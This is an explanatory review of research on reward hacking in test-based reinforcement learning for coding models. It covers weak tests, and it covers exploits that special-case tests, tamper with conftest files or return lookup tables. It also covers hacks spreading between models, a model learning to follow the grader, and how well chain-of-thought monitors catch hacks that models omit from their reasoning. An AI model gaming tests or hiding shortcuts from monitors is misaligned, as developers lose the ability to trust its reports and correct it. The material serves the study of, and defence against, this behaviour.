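The rate depends on the attacker, the tests and the comparison with the developers' fix. Without that comparison, Sonnet 4's figure would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks the only "exploits" that passed were the correct fix. The right-hand column is the safer guide to real errors, since a patch that behaves differently on some unusual input may be a valid alternative. The last row is closest to the situation of a model in training, which wouldn't see the fix, although that model would also get many more attempts. All 49 tasks came from two projects, so other code could give quite different results.

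Some of the exploits were blatant. One checked whether either of the two test functions had called it and, if so, behaved differently. Another applied security settings only to the exact file names that appeared in the test.

A weak test matters more if models learn from the wrong code it accepts. Rajan therefore examined the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent trained on 5,016 attempts at software tasks. Its developers selected these attempts because their patches passed the tests. Although the agent learned by imitating them rather than through GRPO, test results still determined which attempts it imitated.

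Of the 873 attempts that Rajan compared with a reference fix, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer on an input the bug report described. A language model classified 60 of those (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and classified another 32 as wrong, so the rate could be from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on which classifications are accepted. No person checked these classifications. With the same method, the rate was 5.4% in a second public training set and 2.3% in a third, from NVIDIA.

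One of these wrong fixes skipped the exact path that the test checked. Another detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. A third loaded only 400 of 589 components, which looks more like unfinished work than a shortcut. All three passed the tests, so the agent learned from them in the same way.

The audit also compared the wrong patches that tests would accept with the patches models actually submit. Rajan found 23 hackable tasks in a sample of 100 from SWE-bench Pro V2, even though its maintainers had spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks. Yet among 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had submitted to DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, a strict review by language models confirmed only 12 as wrong, which puts the error rate at 0.9% or higher. TestJack, a separate audit that Rajan cites, used different models and a different standard of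 proof, and rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. These estimates are too far apart to establish how often passing patches are wrong.

Repairing weak tests automatically can introduce incorrect ones. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the developers' fix. In the leap-year example, a similar error would be a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year. The divisible-by-four rule would then be the only program to pass, with an advantage of +0.75, and training would penalise the correct rule.

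### How the habit spreads

A model that learns to special-case one set of tests might do so only on those tests, but the tendency could also carry over to other tasks or lead to other kinds of misbehaviour.

This concern comes mainly from Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, reinforcement learning drew out hacks based on information the models had already learned about the testing environment. Rajan's summary says the hacking then generalised to broader misalignment, meaning behaviour outside the coding tasks that went against the developers' intentions.

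One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests the reward hack so that the model isn't learning to do something forbidden. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that inoculation prompting can still generalise in undesirable ways.

Another possible defence is to teach the model good character first. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that included the rule "Never Game an Evaluation". They used invented documents about the rules, examples of the model following them, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against the constitution. They then trained both the original model and the character-trained versions with reinforcement learning in coding environments that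 rewarded hacks.

The original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on held-out programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a hack can pass. The character-trained models also learned to hack. Continuing to reward them during this training for following the constitution didn't reduce the hacking.

The habit spread less to unfamiliar tasks. Khursheed and colleagues also tested the models on short writing tasks with an obvious flaw in the scoring, such as a thank-you note graded by how many times it used phrases like "grateful". The original model hacked these only slightly more often after the coding training, and the character-trained models still hacked them less often than the original did. Character training therefore still reduced hacking on tasks unlike the coding environments, but it failed in the coding environments themselves, which directly rewarded breaking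 the rule.

Hacks can also spread between models without any further training. Hu and colleagues trained four open models on difficult programming problems with the leaky pytest evaluator, after first exposing them to documents about how the testing environment worked. Tampering emerged in all four. The researchers then took programs from two of these models and gave them to other coding models as references for new problems. Here are the shares of the other models' programs that were confirmed hacks:

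| Model receiving the examples | 3 programs from conftest hacker | 10 programs from conftest hacker | 10 programs from early-exit hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues think the conftest hack spread more easily because the file looks like an ordinary part of a test suite, while a command that ends the program early looks out of place. This supports the point about intent, since a model may copy a tampering file because it resembles part of a normal project. Most of the open models that received examples almost never adopted the hacks. That may reflect weaker ability rather than better behaviour, but this explanation doesn't apply to GPT-5.5.

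Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare hack would become more common as models pass programs along a chain. Suppose each model sees *k* programs from the previous one. Let *θ* be the chance that it hacks when exactly one of those programs is a hack, and *u* the chance that it solves the problem properly when none is. While hacks remain rare, their share of the passing programs changes at each step by a factor of roughly:

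*kθ* ÷ *u*

With five programs and a *θ* of 4%, the numerator is 0.2. The share of hacks then falls to 40% of its previous level at each step if the model can solve half the problems, but doubles if it can solve only a tenth. This fits the researchers' finding that genuine solutions generally diluted the hacks on the full set of problems, while on hard problems some chains kept hacking after the original hacker had left.

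### A model that follows the grader

These habits might be separate tricks, or the model might have learned a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without being a reward-seeker. For example, the divisible-by-four rule passes the original leap-year tests whether or not the model has any beliefs about them.

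A reward-seeker and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguished them by changing the model's beliefs. Applied to the leap-year example, their method would train one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader checks century years but users don't care about them. A second copy would train on documents saying that users care about century years but the grader doesn't check them. If the first copy handled 1900 correctly and the second didn't, the model would be following the grader.

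The beliefs were instilled through training because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one example from the paper, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The main experiments used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the task only by breaking that promise. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and others learned the reverse.

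A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the larger change was the drop to 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

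The model also sided with the grader more often as training went on, on average, in 14 coding evaluations of style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers, the model's choices changed little during training.

Training in reward hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference. In the researchers' tests, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained this way shifted its behaviour towards that preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. This is the best evidence here that learning to cheat on tests can affect a model's behaviour beyond the specific ways of cheating it learns.

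The o3 results come from versions that OpenAI saved partway through training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) also tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on checkable rewards. The effect did not replicate. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it shows that such training doesn't necessarily produce a reward-seeker.

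### Why varied training could help and hurt

The usual fix for a narrow rule is more varied training. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known game-playing agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin around during training would make that a poor strategy, just as testing the year 1900 makes the divisible-by-four rule for leap years a poor one.

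Varying the training tasks may not cure reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will do well on all of them. Variety could even favor reward-seeking over narrow tricks. Suppose training produces 1,000 rewarded rollouts. If they all come from leap-year tasks, a leap-year trick and a general habit of guessing what the grader rewards could each be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If they come equally from 100 kinds of task, the leap-year trick can be reinforced at most 10 times, while the general habit can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

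*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training, as long as the training is diverse enough. When initial rarity and training diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating is roughly a straight line. This means that if reward-seeking starts out rarer by some factor, multiplying the diversity of the training by another factor can offset the difference.

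Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research study training more broadly in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it against several reinforcement learning set-ups, and argue that such measurements give researchers a shared way to test arguments about training that are now mostly qualitative.

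Solving each task properly can earn rewards across many kinds of task, just as reward-seeking can. If the tests were sound, a model that understands calendars, reads specifications carefully and checks unusual cases would earn just as many of those 1,000 rewards as a reward-seeker. Variety alone therefore favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it doesn't determine which general strategy the model learns. Faulty tests favour reward-seeking because they reward answers that a model trying to solve the task wouldn't give. Better tests remove that advantage, but they don't penalise a reward-seeker that gives correct answers for the wrong reason.

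OpenAI has evidence that good habits can spread too. It used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward beneficial traits, and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. The gains also persisted under adversarial pressure. This is in slight tension with Khursheed and colleagues' finding that character training didn't stop a model from learning to hack. The two findings are compatible if broad good habits persist under many kinds of pressure but not when further training directly rewards breaking them.

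### When tests teach real skill

Test-based rewards remain popular because they work. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software, published between 2018 and 2025, and credit such systems with leading results in writing programs, fixing bugs and resolving issues in large codebases. ReflexiCoder's gains on LiveCodeBench, for example, would be hard to achieve with lookup tables. SWE-agent-LM-32B resolved 40.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, although several per cent of its training examples appear to have been wrong fixes. Some of the 40.2% counted as resolved may also be wrong, but probably not most.

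Alternatives to test-based rewards can also reinforce narrow rules. Rewarding a program for resembling a reference solution can penalize correct programs that look different and favor nearly identical ones that contain a fatal bug. Masud and colleagues recommend using tests as the main reward whenever the code can run, with other signals to supplement them. One system they describe, Posterior-GRPO, rewards good reasoning only if the resulting program passes its tests.

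Training reinforces a hack more strongly when the model rarely succeeds without one. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 passes by tampering with the tests. If the other 15 fail, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the hack gets an advantage of about +0.94. If 13 of the others solve the problem properly and two fail, the mean is 0.875 and the hack gets only +0.125. The risk is therefore greatest on hard problems with tests that the model can exploit. Hu and colleagues trained on a deliberately hard set of problems, so their results may exaggerate the risk on problems that a model can usually solve.

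Knowledge of the exploit also matters, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model tries. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, models that had only read documents about the testing environment, or had only undergone reinforcement learning, passed on almost no hacks to other models. But a capable model may already know these tricks from its original training data, so developers can't rely for long on models not knowing them.

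Good graders can withstand a determined attack. Rajan gave an AI agent up to an hour per task to try to fool the graders in a set of scientific computing problems, and it never succeeded on the 61 tasks it finished. But when Rajan tried the cruder approach of corrupting correct outputs, 5 of 40 graders accepted at least one clearly wrong result. One of them accepted tables with key values missing.

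Weak tests may also do less damage than their frequency suggests. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment, with its analysis fixed in advance, on whether leaky tests hurt GRPO training on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The difference on held-out problems was only 0.20 percentage points. But a model can usually earn the reward on such easy exercises by solving them, so the result is weak evidence about the long, difficult tasks that now make up much of the training for coding agents.

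## Whether reward training leaves shortcuts visible in the reasoning

A model that has learned to exploit weak tests may describe the exploit in its chain of thought before using it, so a monitor reading that reasoning can catch the hack even when the finished code looks normal. Findings on how training affects this seem to conflict at first. In one set of experiments, training on a faulty reward produced hacks that the models rarely mentioned. In another, ordinary training made it easier to see what had influenced a model's answer.

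### Scoring what a monitor catches

Both sets of experiments use g-mean², the score that Guan and colleagues introduced for monitorability. In its simplest form it is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of hacks that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest rollouts that it clears. The monitor's score is TPR × TNR, so if it flags 18 of 100 hacks and clears 95 of 100 honest rollouts, it scores 0.18 × 0.95 = 0.171. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, because one of the two rates is 0.

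Flagging rollouts by coin toss would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is higher than the monitor's score in the example. But the monitor still separates hacks from honest rollouts better than a coin toss, since it flags 18% of hacks and only 5% of honest rollouts. A low score can therefore mean that the reasoning contains little evidence of hacking, or that the monitor requires a lot of evidence before it flags a rollout.

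A second version, intervention g-mean², compares a changed condition with a control to account for behaviour that would have happened anyway. For example, if 67% of a model's programs count as hacks after training on a faulty reward, compared with 15% after training on a sound one, only (67 − 15) ÷ 67 of the hacks, or about 78%, are due to the faulty reward. If the monitor flags 18% of all the hacks, the formula divides 0.18 by 0.78 to get a true positive rate of about 23%. It then multiplies this by the geometric mean of the true negative rates from the two conditions.

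### Training on the wrong reward

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained two copies of the same model on the same prompts. One copy was trained with a true reward, which matched the stated task, and the other with a misspecified reward, which rewarded something the task didn't require. The prompts didn't indicate which reward a copy had, so any difference between the copies came from training.

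They used three tasks:

- **Length.** The prompt set a word limit. The misspecified reward paid only for responses that exceeded it.
- **Judging.** The model divided a preference score between two responses that people had liked equally, one written by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model. The true reward favoured an even split, and the misspecified one favoured giving 0.9 to Gemini.
- **Coding.** The model solved medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The true reward required a program to pass all ten tests. The misspecified reward required it to pass at least one test and fail at least one.

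Yan and Hewitt trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano three times each per task and reward, using a method like GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. The monitor, gpt-5.6-luna, read the task and the chain of thought, but not the final output, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing the stated aim.

The table shows the range across the three models. Its last column uses the simple form of g-mean², which here measures whether the monitor could identify which reward a copy had trained on.

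| Task | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.30–0.34 |
| Judging | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.01–0.26 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking rollouts. In the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as many words. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written each response. Yan and Hewitt argue that this happens because a model mainly reasons about what the prompt asks, while training changes what it does. The reward depended only on the output, so the model could earn it without mentioning the change.

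A better monitor helped only a little. Replacing gpt-4.1-mini with gpt-5.6-luna raised the simple score by 0.12 on average and the intervention score by 0.09, but the new monitor caught no more of the hacks in the judging task.

The coding scores varied widely between repeated runs of the same model. In some runs, the gpt-oss models' reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor almost nothing to read. In others, the models drafted their programs in the chain of thought, and the monitor found the bug in the draft. This is closer to code review than to catching a model admitting to a hack, since a monitor could have found the same bug in the finished program.

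Yan and Hewitt also gave the trained models' reasoning to the original, untrained model and let it write the output. In the length task, the untrained model exceeded the limit 85% to 93% of the time, because the reasoning listed so many topics that the answer ran long. The reasoning thus helped cause the hack without stating it. In coding, the untrained model wrote partly failing programs only 26% to 36% of the time, about half the trained models' own rates. Many of the trained models' failures therefore seem to arise after the reasoning ends, as the model writes the code. But the comparison is imperfect, because the untrained model sometimes replaced the reasoning with its own.

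The scores could have been low because the misspecified reward openly contradicted the prompt. Yan and Hewitt tested this by repeating the length experiment without stating the word limit. The average score fell further, from 0.32 to 0.23, so the contradiction wasn't necessary for low scores. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose score rose from 0.34 to 0.51 because it listed more topics, which let the monitor infer that a long answer was coming. This version is weaker evidence of hidden misbehaviour, since a model that has never seen a limit has no reason to mention breaking it.

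### A reward that pays for bugs

The coding task is the closest of the three to ordinary test-based training, but its misspecified reward is artificial. It accepted only wrong programs, whereas weak tests normally accept the right programs along with some wrong ones.

The four leap-year programs from the previous section show that the misspecified reward trains a model to break working code, whereas ordinary weak tests only fail to discourage shortcuts. Suppose the tests cover 2023, 2024, 2000 and 1900. The correct program, which uses the full rule, passes all four, so it gets a reward of 0. The divisible-by-four rule, the lookup table and the program that calls every year a leap year each pass some tests and fail others, so each gets 1. The mean reward is 0.75, so the correct program has an advantage of −0.75 and the other three have +0.25. Under the original weak tests, the correct program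 had the same +0.25 advantage as the shortcuts.

The effect of this on the results is unclear. A model can plant a bug by changing a single comparison, which takes little planning and may leave no trace in the reasoning. Building a lookup table or tampering with the test runner takes more steps, and the model may have to write some of them down, so real hacks could be easier to spot than planted bugs. But a model that writes the divisible-by-four rule in good faith has no bad intention to reveal, so a monitor looking for one would miss the error even if the model reasoned openly.

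The hack label in the coding task is also rough. It covered any program that passed some of the ten tests and failed others, including honest mistakes, so even the control models had hack rates of 11% to 15%. The length and judging tasks don't have this problem, since the control models never hacked there. The lowest scores came from judging, so the main finding doesn't depend on the coding task, although its size in real coding environments remains uncertain.

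### Putting the reward into words

Because the models tended to discuss whatever was in the prompt, Yan and Hewitt tried putting a description of the reward there during training. They assumed that the developer doesn't know what is wrong with the reward, so the description has to come from the training data. Their method, reward description training, works like this:

1. During a first training run, save the model's attempts at 50 set-aside prompts, together with the rewards. Pick the five prompts on which the rewards varied most.
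2. Show these attempts and rewards to another language model and ask it for eight guesses at what the reward favours.
3. Add each guess to the untrained model's prompt in turn, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. Start training again from the original model. Include the chosen description in the prompt for half of the rollouts, then train the model to reproduce the high-reward rollouts from a prompt without it.

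For coding, one description called the reward "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent". A model that reads this tends to repeat it in its reasoning and gets more reward by acting on it. Step 4 therefore reinforces reasoning in which the model states the real aim. The model learns to produce this reasoning from the plain prompt, so it continues to do so after training, when there is no description.

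Including the description in only half the rollouts mattered. In early experiments every rollout included the description, and nearly all of them mentioned the reward, even those that scored badly. Mentioning the reward therefore made no difference to a rollout's score, so there was no reason for training to reinforce it.

The share of rollouts that the monitor correctly flagged rose from 18% to 85%. Across all tasks and models, the simple score rose from 0.17 to 0.59 and the intervention score from 0.13 to 0.37. These are the coding results, before and after:

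| Model | Hack rate | Simple g-mean² | Intervention g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% → 55% | 0.26 → 0.85 | 0.27 → 0.30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% → 59% | 0.24 → 0.63 | 0.20 → 0.31 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 59% → 66% | 0.01 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.15 |

The intervention score rose much less because models trying to fail some of the tests sometimes wrote programs that failed all ten. Those programs earned no reward and didn't count as hacks, so the score penalised the monitor for flagging them, even when the chain of thought included remarks such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

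The models mostly kept hacking, so the method's benefit is that a monitor can see the hack. A developer might do better to stop after step 3, read the description and repair the reward, but the descriptions aren't reliable enough to use without further checks. For two of the models trained on the sound coding reward, the description wrongly suggested that the reward favoured familiar-looking solutions and might reject valid unusual ones, which would have led a developer who believed it to look for a nonexistent fault.

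The monitor made similar mistakes. In the judging task, the description of the true reward favoured a near tie "regardless of response quality", and the monitor flagged some correctly trained models for reasoning that way.

Each of these flaws could also be described in a sentence, but a large collection of coding tasks with a different gap in each set of tests might have no single useful description.

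### Ordinary training and hints in the prompt

Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-4B, rewarding them only for correct answers and the right format. To measure monitorability, they added misleading hints to test questions, such as a Stanford professor's supposed view or code that appeared to leak the grader's answer. A monitor then judged whether the hint had influenced the response.

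Xiong and colleagues used the intervention form of g-mean², with the hint as the condition they changed. The table shows the gains on science, coding and general-knowledge questions, averaged over the two models.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
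| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The early gain is measured from the starting score to the best score in the first 300 steps, and the later gain is measured from that early peak. This exaggerates the contrast between the two periods, because the best of several noisy scores will usually be above the starting score even if nothing has changed. This bias is less likely to explain why some training data did so much better than others.

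Instruction-following data, which consists of prompts with requirements that a program can check, also helped when Xiong and colleagues added it late. They trained models for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and then for another 600 on instruction following alone. Qwen3-4B's highest score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 for the version trained without this data. For the DeepSeek model, the scores were 0.566 and 0.420.

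The models with the extra stage had trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, so longer training may explain some of the improvement. Variety in the data also seems to matter, since the DeepSeek model reached only 0.388 when trained on instruction-following data alone, which was lower than with the mixture that left this data out. In models that hadn't trained on instruction-following data, monitorability was only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to how well they followed instructions, so it wasn't just a by-product of getting better at that skill.

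Training may have produced the gains partly by making the models draw more on the prompt. Xiong and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each part of the earlier text. Models with higher scores drew more on the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, but their answers tended to draw less on the reasoning. They warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", because a model may mention a hint only because it draws heavily on the prompt, even if its reasoning doesn't determine the answer.

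As a check, researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought to see whether the final answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, the results mostly rose and fell with the monitorability scores, which is reassuring. The relationship was less consistent for the DeepSeek model.

The evidence that longer responses during training may reduce the gain comes only from the DeepSeek model. When Xiong and colleagues trained it on mathematics and raised the response limit from 4,096 tokens to 8,192, its average monitorability score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, and its score on coding questions fell from 0.47 to 0.30. They suggest that the extra room encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning, which would fit the concern about self-reflection, but they didn't measure how much of the additional text was reflection.

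Difficult training problems had a larger effect. The average score was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.36 after medium ones, but only 0.21 after hard ones. Xiong and colleagues think the model succeeded too rarely on hard problems to develop consistent ways of reasoning. GRPO also reinforces a successful hack most strongly when successes are rare, so hard problems with weak tests could be a particularly bad combination.

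### How both findings can be right

The two teams' monitors had to detect different kinds of influence on the model's answer. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the influence was a sentence in the prompt, which the model could quote. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, it was a history of past rewards that had changed the model's weights. The hacking and honest copies saw identical prompts, so the model had no such sentence to quote. The rewards also differed, since Xiong and colleagues never rewarded a model for following a misleading hint.

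Both patterns could occur in one model. Suppose a developer trains a model on date problems whose tests never include a century year. The model gradually stops writing the leap-year rule for century years, because omitting it doesn't lower its reward. If a later prompt contains a comment such as "the tests only cover 2001 to 2099", the model may mention the comment in its reasoning and do well on a hint-based evaluation. Without the comment, it may omit the rule and never mention the omission. A developer who tested only with hints could see monitorability improve and still miss the learned shortcut.

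In 2025 experiments, Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The rate rose at first with ordinary reinforcement learning, then levelled off.

In a separate experiment, researchers rewarded a model for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Putting the hint in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the model mention it. Whether it did so also depended on the reward, which supports Yan and Hewitt's finding in a more natural kind of hack.

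### Rewards for looking clean

The reward for Yan and Hewitt's models did not depend on whether the hack was visible, so it gave them no incentive to hide it. Rewarding a model for looking well behaved adds that incentive. In 2025, OpenAI penalised a coding model when its reasoning showed an intention to hack. The model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning but continued to hack.

Even when developers take the precaution of grading only the output, training can still make the reasoning less informative. Drori and colleagues' paper on output supervision shows two ways this can happen. First, as Korbak and colleagues had warned, a model that learns to write clean-looking answers may start to write clean-looking reasoning too. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning before it. If a model that doesn't mention a shortcut in its reasoning is also less likely to mention it in the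 answer, rewarding clean answers will reinforce leaving the shortcut out of both.

A small invented example shows the second effect. A model produces eight rollouts that all use the same shortcut, and a grader gives 1 to each answer that doesn't mention it and 0 to each that does. Four rollouts discuss the shortcut in their reasoning, and three of them also mention it in the answer. The other four don't discuss it in their reasoning, and only one of them mentions it in the answer. The mean reward is 0.5, so each rewarded rollout has an advantage of +0.5 and each unrewarded one −0.5. The advantages sum to −1 for the four rollouts that discuss the shortcut in their reasoning and +1 for the four that don't. Training therefore favours reasoning that omits the shortcut, even though the grader never reads the reasoning.

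Hadida and colleagues (2026) report that models that learn to obscure their reasoning through output supervision can also do so on tasks they weren't trained on.

Grading the reasoning doesn't always make it noticeably harder to monitor. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded some chains of thought during reinforcement learning and found no clear loss of monitorability. The effect may depend on what the grader rewards. Yan and Hewitt cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) as finding that reasoning can become obscured when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. OpenAI's 2025 penalty created this conflict, because the model could earn a reward by hacking but lost some of it by mentioning the hack in its reasoning. A grader that sees the reasoning while judging something else may create little or no conflict.

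Developers can't always tell in advance whether two rewards will conflict, so it is sensible to avoid putting training pressure on the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, advises them in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal.

### Frontier models at the end of 2026

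Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found that models are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some of the properties involved are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working. AISI tests models on mathematics problems without written reasoning, and rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had exceeded about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI's earlier estimates, from September, were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned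 at the time that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

Even if the estimate of 40 minutes is too high, the change matters for test-based rewards. A programmer could notice in much less time that a set of tests never checks a century year. If a model can do the same without writing anything, a monitor that reads only the reasoning may miss it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of Astra's lower scores on the standard evaluations to shorter reasoning. Astra's chains of thought often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and some were empty. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer.

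Researchers altered the tasks in two sets of tests, one that included a patient's opinion in a health question and another that tested for destructive actions. The changes influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Longer reasoning did not eliminate this mismatch, which resembles the results of the older hint experiments.

Impossible Coding Tasks, which looks for reward hacking, has the results most relevant to test-based rewards. Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more likely to say openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate obfuscation, and attributes most of the gap between short chains of thought to where the monitor drew the line between a hack and normal coding.

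Longer chains of thought caused a different problem with Sol. The monitor wrongly flagged some of Sol's honest rollouts because their reasoning contained temporary hacks that Sol later undid, or other tricks that looked suspicious. Self-correction could therefore make monitoring less accurate. When a model considers a shortcut, rejects it and writes a proper solution, the shortcut still appears in its reasoning, so the monitor has to detect the reversal to classify the rollout correctly.

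Astra's actions and final outputs were easier to monitor than Sol's, which partly makes up for the weaker evidence in its reasoning. But monitors that had access to everything, as OpenAI's production system does, still generally did worse on Astra.

OpenAI hasn't established what caused the decline. It found that Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened in the same way with earlier models. It is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the reasoning wasn't the cause. In a November study of models at several stages of development, OpenAI found that base models that predict text better and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Some of the decline may therefore come from models becoming more capable, which would be harder to reverse than a badly designed reward.

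Recent models are better at concealing things when told to, but they can also leave shortcuts out of their reasoning without being told to. AISI defines cheating as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and found that every model it tested attempted it. The models often didn't reason about the cheating in their chain of thought, and didn't reliably admit it when asked. This fits what Yan and Hewitt saw in smaller models, but it doesn't show that faulty rewards were the cause.

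Since much of Astra's decline comes from shorter reasoning, making models write more could recover some of the lost monitorability. Guan and colleagues found that a developer could replace a model running at low reasoning effort with a smaller one that reasons for longer and is about as capable and easier to monitor, though it uses more compute overall. Longer reasoning would help least with shortcuts like those in Yan and Hewitt's length task, where the models wrote a lot about the word limit but didn't mention that they were going to break it.

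## Monitors that look for reward hacking

When a model takes a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, a monitor needs other evidence to detect it, such as the model's code and actions or the activations inside the network. A developer can also test how much of the reasoning the model needed to earn its reward.

Suppose a model has written the leap-year lookup table, which lists the answers for the tested years. A monitor that reads the reasoning might find a remark about copying the test cases, while one that reads the code could find the table itself. A probe might detect an activation pattern that also appeared during earlier shortcuts. The last method would check whether the model could pass the tests after writing only a small part of its reasoning.

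### Reading the reasoning

A monitor that reads reasoning is usually a language model prompted with the task, the chain of thought and a description of reward hacking. It returns a verdict or a score. The model needs no special training, and it can quote the sentence it flagged, which makes its verdict easier to check.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, show that a model's reasoning may give such a monitor little evidence of reward hacking. They trained models on mathematics problems in which the right answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. Some models made a mistake partway through their reasoning that led them to the leaked answer. The monitor, Qwen2.5-72B, relied mostly on these logical errors, and in one test its F1 score levelled off near 0.7. In another version of the task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct.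 The models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer, so their reasoning contained almost no evidence of the hack.

Larger monitors did better, but the 72-billion-parameter model did little better than the one with 14 billion. The monitor also caught more hacks when the shortcut was harder to use. Wang and colleagues replaced a leaked answer of 12 with a sum such as 3 × 3 + 3, which the model had to work out in the text. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that reasoning is most revealing when the model needs it.

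### Reading the code and actions

A monitor can instead read the finished program, the changes to files and the commands the model ran. It may be a language model, or a simpler program that checks, for example, whether the test file has changed. This doesn't rely on the monitored model to describe its own behaviour, but the monitor has to distinguish a hack from ordinary bad code.

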